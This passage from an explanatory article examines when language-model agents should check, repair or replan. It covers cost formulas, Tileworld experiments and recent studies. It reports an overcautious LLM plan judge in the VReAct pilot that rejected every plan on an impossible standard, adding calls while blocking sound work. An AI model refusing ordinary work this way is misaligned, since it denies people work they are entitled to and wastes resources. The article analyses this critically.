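| The same under stress, Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
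| Single tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

The paper's main result is in the second row, where VRR-Stop beat five fixed rounds by 60.6 percentage points. But it beat making no repairs by only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding harmful revisions. Stopping once most of the votes accepted an answer scored 69.0%, almost as high as VRR-Stop.

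Always running five rounds of repair worked best on the ordinary school mathematics test, where the repairer corrected 42% of wrong answers in the first round and made only 2% of correct answers wrong. An agent that never revised its plans would have missed this improvement, and the fallback achieved about half of it.

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B as the critic, whose $J$ was only 0.03. The critic rejected 61% of valid answers, but the estimation method estimated 8%, and a larger sample made the estimate worse. The rule therefore gave rejections too much weight and kept revising correct answers. The fallback avoided nearly all of this damage by mostly keeping the first answer.

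Only the tests on tool calls resemble agents' plans. For single calls, five rounds of revision cut accuracy by more than half, and neither VRR-Stop nor the fallback did better than leaving the call unrevised. In a separate test with tool calls over several turns of a conversation, the repairer broke only about 4% of correct answers and rarely fixed wrong ones, so all the methods did about equally well. The models were also small and old by late 2026 standards, so the rates for current agents may be very different.

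### Are the votes independent?

The formula for the odds assumes that votes are independent given whether the plan is valid, but votes from the same model may share a mistake. In the example where each acceptance doubles the odds, eight independent acceptances raise a 50% chance of validity to 99.6%. If the last seven votes only repeat the first, the chance should rise to just 67%.

Wu and colleagues' own results suggest that the assumption fails. In all eight tests of Qwen models, their method underestimated the false acceptance rate by 16 to 31 percentage points. This would happen if the critic accepted certain invalid answers nearly every time, because the method would then count those answers as valid. A more flexible method that allows for such differences between answers lowered the final score in the main stress test from 72.2% to 66.6%.

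Using a different model as the critic may not solve the problem if it tends to make the same mistakes as the generator. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) suggests measuring how often the critic repeats the generator's errors and how often it objects to correct outputs.

### Do the rates stay the same?

Accuracy in the main stress test fell to 11.6%, when it should have settled at about 29% if the first-round rates had stayed constant. In the ordinary test, accuracy after five rounds was 87.5%, compared with the roughly 94% that constant rates would have given. The repairer fixed 41.5% of wrong answers in the first round but only 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because it fixed the easy mistakes first.

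Wu and colleagues also tested a sudden change. They cut the first answers short, so that early revisions helped by completing them, and then corrupted the repairer's copy of the problem from the third round on. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds and fell to 12% after six. VRR-Stop scored 69%, compared with 87% from always stopping after two rounds. The method estimates whether one more revision will help at the current rates, so it can't predict a change in them.

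The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. In one of Reitich's tests, rates measured on a mix of arithmetic problems predicted accuracy on a similar mix with an average error of about 0.8 percentage points. When every problem in a set had the same difficulty, the average error was 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each difficulty level roughly halved this error.

Extra context can also change the rates. When Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model. Developers should therefore measure the rates again when they change the repairer's instructions or other input.

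### Getting new information before trying again

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends trying again only when an outside observation has provided new evidence. A second model's opinion doesn't count if it saw only the same record. For the flight plan, the airline's error message would count, because it could reveal the rule that the critic overlooked.

The repairer also has to use the results of the check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models could call a tool to check whether the web links in their answers worked. In the final answers, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% of GPT-5-nano's. GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

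Outside feedback can also be wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a program that passed all its original tests but failed a new one that came from unreliable reference code. It reduces such false alarms by discarding tests whose reference code has a low reliability score.

Without new information, starting again may be safer than revising. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell over successive revisions, but rose steadily when the model made independent attempts and took the most common answer. Long plans may all differ, so an agent can't always pick the most common one, but it can write several from scratch and have a validator choose one that works.

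## How much checking is worth its cost

Even a check that never damages a plan uses time and tokens, and it sometimes blocks an action that would have worked. Rereading the seat count before every call would usually be unnecessary, but an agent that never reread it would sooner or later cancel a ticket it couldn't replace.

The simple rule below can help determine how much checking is worthwhile. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and a developer would have to estimate the real values for each kind of action.

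### A rule for one check

The rule uses seven quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the plan is false when the agent is about to act.
- $d$ is the detection rate, the chance that the check catches a false plan.
- $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check blocks a sound plan.
- $L$ is the loss from acting on a false plan.
- $r$ is the cost of recovering after the check catches one, for example by finding another flight.
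- $w$ is the cost of a needless block.
- $c$ is the cost of the check itself.

If the agent acts without checking, its expected loss is $pL$. If it checks first, it always pays $c$. A false plan then costs $r$ if the check catches it and $L$ if it doesn't, and a sound plan costs $w$ if the check blocks it. The expected cost is

$$c + p\big(dr + (1-d)L\big) + (1-p)fw.$$

This is less than $pL$ when

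$$p\,d\,(L-r) > c + (1-p)fw.$$

The left side is the expected saving from catching false plans. The right side is the cost of the check plus the expected cost of blocking plans needlessly.

For a plan that may have gone stale, the earlier formula for changing facts gives

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the time since the agent last looked and $\lambda$ is the rate of relevant changes, meaning those that would make the plan fail. (This leaves out faults such as a missing tool, which another reading can't reveal.)

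### A worked example

Suppose a relevant change happens once every ten hours on average, and the agent last looked six minutes ago. Then $\lambda\tau$ is 0.01 and $p$ is about 1%. Suppose also that the check catches 90% of false plans and blocks 5% of sound ones. It costs $0.05 to run, and a recovery and a needless block cost $5 each.

| Loss from a false plan | Expected saving | Expected cost | Does the check pay? |
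|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $4.43 | $0.30 | Yes |
| $20 | $0.13 | $0.30 | No |

The check breaks even when the loss it could prevent is about $38. Needless blocks account for 25 of the 30 cents, so making the check free would lower the break-even point only to about $33. If the check never blocked a sound plan, it would break even at about $11 and be worth running even for the $20 action. For cheap actions, reducing false alarms can matter more than reducing the price of the check. The false-alarm rate also depends on the type of check. ShiftGuard's version guard blocked actions after most harmless changes, while its predicate guard blocked no actions after such changes.

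### Irreversible actions

If an agent can undo an action, $L$ is only the cost of noticing the mistake and reversing it. A failed search wastes a fraction of a cent, which is less than the cost of most recoveries, so checking beforehand can't save money. An irreversible action can make $L$ hundreds of times larger.

The value of a check also depends on when the agent runs it. If the agent discovers that the evening seat is gone while it still holds the morning ticket, $r$ is small. Once it has cancelled that ticket, the same check saves almost nothing, because the traveller needs an expensive replacement anyway and $r$ is almost as large as $L$.

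The rule also uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $500 as a cost of $5. A traveller who can't afford to lose $500 may reasonably want a check that the rule rejects.

### Slow checks

A slow check delays the action, so $c$ should include any loss from the delay. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, give an example from MYCIN, an early expert system for infectious diseases. MYCIN couldn't reach a decision until a laboratory had identified the infection, which could take 48 hours, whereas a physician often has to act sooner on early evidence.

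The world can also change while the check is running. If the check reads the facts at its start and then takes a time $s$, it adds an expected loss of

$$(1-p)(1-f)\big(1-e^{-\lambda s}\big)L,$$

because a plan that was sound at the reading may be false by the time the agent acts. In the $500 example, a one-minute check adds about $0.78 this way. A six-minute check adds about $4.68, which is more than the $4.43 it saves. An agent can avoid most of this by running the slow check first and then quickly rereading the facts most likely to have changed.

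### Checks that share blind spots

A second check is worth less than the first because fewer false plans are left to catch. In the example, the chance that a plan is false falls from about 1% to about 0.1% once it passes the first check. With $500 at stake, a second check with the same price and false-alarm rate is worth its cost only if it catches more than about 57% of the false plans the first one missed.

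A second, independent check with a 90% detection rate would meet that threshold, saving $0.47 at a cost of $0.30. But a check that misses the same faults as the first would catch none of the remaining ones, even if it also catches 90% of all false plans. Developers therefore need to measure the second check's detection rate on the false plans that the first one accepts.

### Measuring damage only when the answer matters

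A check has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. Tewari proves this for one particular check, in which an agent measures how much of its plan a disruption has damaged before it decides whether to repair the plan. Let $x$ be the share of remaining steps affected, and let the fallback be the better of making a new plan and giving up. The value of measuring $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U_{\text{repair}}(x),\, U_{\text{fallback}})\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{repair}}(x)],\, U_{\text{fallback}}\big).$$

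In the first term, the agent learns the damage before choosing, while in the second it has to choose based on the average. The agent should measure the damage if the difference between the two terms is greater than the cost of measuring.

In the earlier example of Tewari's model, when nobody else relied on the plan, the advantage of repair over a new plan was $3 - 10x$, where $x$ is the level of damage. Repair was therefore better below 30% damage, and a new plan was better above it. The next table assumes that the agent considers two levels of damage equally likely.

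| Possible damage | Advantage of repair | Value of measuring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50% | 2 or −2 | 1 |
| 20% or 40% | 1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| 35% or 95% | −0.5 or −6.5 | 0 |

The agent is most uncertain in the last row, but it should make a new plan in either case, so finding out which is true wouldn't help. Measuring the damage helps only when the possible levels fall on both sides of the threshold. If disruptions to some service always wreck most of a plan, an agent can replan every time without measuring the damage.

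The same reasoning shows that the rule for a single check is incomplete, because it compares checking only with acting unchecked. The agent could also discard the old plan without checking it and make a new one from fresh facts. Suppose that this costs $5 and always produces a sound plan, and that the other numbers are the same as in the worked example.

| Loss from a false plan | Check if the last reading is older than | Replan without checking if it is older than |
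|---|---|---|
| $20 | 13 minutes | 14 hours |
| $100 | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
| $500 | 24 seconds | 54 minutes |
| $5,000 | 2.4 seconds | 6 minutes |

The upper limit exists because the check misses one false plan in ten. When a mistake would cost $5,000 and the reading is more than about six minutes old, the expected loss from a missed false plan is more than the cost of a new plan. A more reliable check would raise the limit.

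### Bold and cautious agents

In the early 1990s, researchers were already studying how often an agent should reconsider its plans. Many of their experiments used Tileworld, a simulated grid in which a robot earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette, who presented Tileworld in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), designed it so that experimenters could vary both how the robot reasoned and how the world behaved.

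In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that committing to a plan can be effective.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to buy fuel, build stockpiles and match tiles to the shapes of holes. The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before its plan was complete, though a new option could still interrupt it if it was important enough.

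The most committed agent scored higher at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage was greatest at moderate rates. Pollack's explanation is that a slow world offers few new options, so ignoring them saves little reasoning, and an agent has enough time to consider them anyway. In a fast world, an agent loses more by stopping to reason, but it also loses more by missing an opportunity. Both agents also scored so low in the fastest world that there was little room for a difference.

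Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. Their robot only had to visit holes. The bold agent never replanned on the way to a hole, while the cautious agent replanned before every step. The adaptive agent compared three numbers: its distance to the hole it was heading for, the average distance to a square on the grid, and the estimated number of new holes since it last reconsidered. It kept going if

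$$\text{distance to hole} < \frac{\text{average distance}}{\text{new holes}}.$$

If the average distance is 10 squares and one new hole has probably appeared, the agent reconsiders when its target is 10 or more squares away. With four new holes, it reconsiders when the target is at least 2.5 squares away.

The researchers varied how fast the world changed and how many time steps it took to make a new plan (zero, one, two or four). Each setting had 25 runs of 15,000 steps. They scored each agent by the share of the available points it earned.

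When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious one did better once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. The adaptive agent beat both. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most because it kept stopping to plan. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

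The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. More can change during a longer planning period, so the resulting plan is more likely to be out of date. The single-check rule favours fewer checks as each one takes more time, but slower planning also increases the expected benefit of checking.

These experiments support adjusting how often an agent reconsiders its plan to how fast the world changes and how many resources thinking takes, but they don't show how often modern agents should reconsider. Schut and Wooldridge told the adaptive agent how quickly holes appeared, and that rate stayed fixed, whereas the developer of a booking agent may have to estimate how often seats sell. Their robot could also see the whole grid at every step without using any resources, so only thinking used them. A tool-using agent often has to spend resources on observation as well.

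### A judge that rejected every plan

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a small pilot study, measured what different checks add to a language-model agent. The agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to answer questions that required combining four facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. Five versions of the agent had the same search tools but different combinations of planning and checking. Some checks applied fixed rules, such as requiring an answer to be present and of the right type. Others used the same model as a judge.

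The plan judge rejected all five plans it checked, typically because a plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plans couldn't fix this. After repeated rejections, the software dropped the plan and gave the agent the whole question as a single task.

A judge that rejects everything has a 100% detection rate and a 100% false-alarm rate. Its verdict gives no information because the developer already knows what it will be. The agent gave the same results as a version with no planner and no judge, but averaged 14.8 model calls per run instead of 11.8.

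Dropping the plans seemed to help. Only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs with fixed rules but no plan. Afoud and Wu suggest two reasons. Dividing 12 steps among four subtasks left three for each, barely enough to search, read and answer. Also, an early mistake spoiled every later subtask. In one run, the agent had to identify the Italian navigator who explored a coast for England. It named the wrong man, then James Cook. The fixed rules accepted each answer because it was a name that appeared in the paragraphs.

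The fixed rules, which needed no model calls, rejected 24 outputs, and eight of these rejections led to a different answer that then passed. The judges of answers, which needed a model call for each check, rejected three outputs and produced one such correction. That correction replaced an answer that was only a placeholder, which three more lines of code could have caught. Afoud and Wu therefore suggest running a judge during development and turning any fault it catches repeatedly into a fixed rule. This makes sense under the cost rule, because a nearly free check can be worth running even if it catches few faults, as long as it rarely blocks a sound plan.

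The sample is too small to support any of these rates. There were five questions, and the second pass over them usually repeated the first, so the 15 runs without a plan amount to five questions counted three times. The paper also reports that the agent with plans and fixed rules repeated its results exactly, yet had one success in ten runs, which can't both be right. The pilot does show that a judge can be useless in this way and that planning can hurt a weak agent with a tight budget.

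It also can't show that the fixed rules caused the improvement over the unchecked agents, which answered nothing. The checked agents had other safeguards, including one that blocked identical repeat searches. That safeguard alone might have prevented the endless loops that the unchecked agents got stuck in.

### What verification costs in practice

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tests a larger system called VERIMAP. Its planner, GPT-4.1, divides a task into parts and writes tests for each part, some as Python code and others as instructions for a critic. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, carries out the parts and acts as the critic. If a part fails its tests three times, the planner makes a new plan.

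In VERIMAP, carrying out the work cost the most, followed by verification and then planning. Planning cost more than in a similar system with a generic critic because it included writing tests. On programming tasks, those tests made verification much cheaper, because running Python code costs less than asking a model. VERIMAP generally cost more than a single agent, but only by something on the order of a tenth of a cent per task.

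Checking costs more than the verification itself, because every rejection sends work back to the executor, and sometimes to the planner. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, VERIMAP averaged 1.85 rounds of planning per task, compared with 1.07 for the system with the generic critic.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each system got right.

| Tasks | No verification | Generic critic | VERIMAP | Single GPT-4.1 agent |
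|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 68.4 |
| Basic programming | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 90.2 |
| Difficult programming | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 36.5 |
| School mathematics | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 91.8 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 40.8 |

VERIMAP did best on all five sets, but it beat the single agent by less than two percentage points on school mathematics and by less than half a point on Olympiad problems. An agent that usually succeeds by itself makes few errors for verification to catch. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the extra cost over the generic critic was larger on easy tasks, where the benefit was smaller.

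The difficult programming tasks also show how much checks can differ. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, assuming those are shares of all 74 tasks.

| | Generic critic | VERIMAP's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers accepted | 53 of 53 | 17 of 44 |
| Correct final answers rejected | 0 of 21 | 16 of 30 |

The generic critic accepted every wrong final answer. VERIMAP's tests rejected more than half of the wrong answers, but also about half of the correct ones. These figures can't serve directly as $d$ and $f$, because they describe final answers, after the system has corrected some of the faults it caught.

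Such a high rate of false alarms is tolerable here because a needless rejection usually leads only to another cheap attempt. It would be much less acceptable if every rejection interrupted a person. The study provides useful evidence about how costs divide between planning, execution and checking, but little about $L$ in tasks such as bookings, because a wrong answer in these tests did no further harm and nothing changed while the models worked.

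### How often to make a new plan

An agent can also plan too often. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should make a new plan only if the expected improvement over the old one exceeds

$$C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first two terms are the computation used to write the plan and the delay this causes. The third is the harm from switching plans too often, as when an agent starts towards one goal, turns back for another and finishes neither. This harm grows as the agent plans more often and shrinks as its plans get better.

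To look for this effect, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play two games while planning at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. In one, the agent had to find its way through a network it could only partly see. The other was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They ran each setting 100 times. In both games, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the network game, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often, which fits the idea that frequent planning made it indecisive.

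More planning therefore used more compute and produced worse results, much as heavier prompting did in the experiments described earlier. The pattern was similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text adventure, though the best planning frequency varied.

Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 Crafter games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals. They then trained it further by having it play the game with a penalty for longer plans. The trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model, 0.387 against 0.379, and generated 85% fewer tokens. It had been trained on this game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing when to plan.

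When the researchers skipped the example games and relied on practice alone, the model that could choose when to plan did worse than one that never planned. An agent may therefore need to learn how to plan usefully before it can learn when to plan.

How detailed a plan is also affects how often an agent needs a new one. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a general plan stays useful for longer than a detailed one but gives less guidance. If an agent plans to book the 19:00 flight and it sells out, the agent needs a new plan, but a plan to "take an evening flight" still works if the 20:30 has seats. The general plan therefore has a lower $\lambda$ in the rule for a single check.

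Both games paused while the model computed, so $C_{\text{latency}}$ was zero and no plan could become outdated before it was finished. In an environment that keeps changing while the model plans, frequent planning would cause more delay, but old plans would also fail sooner. The best planning frequency could therefore be higher or lower than in these games.
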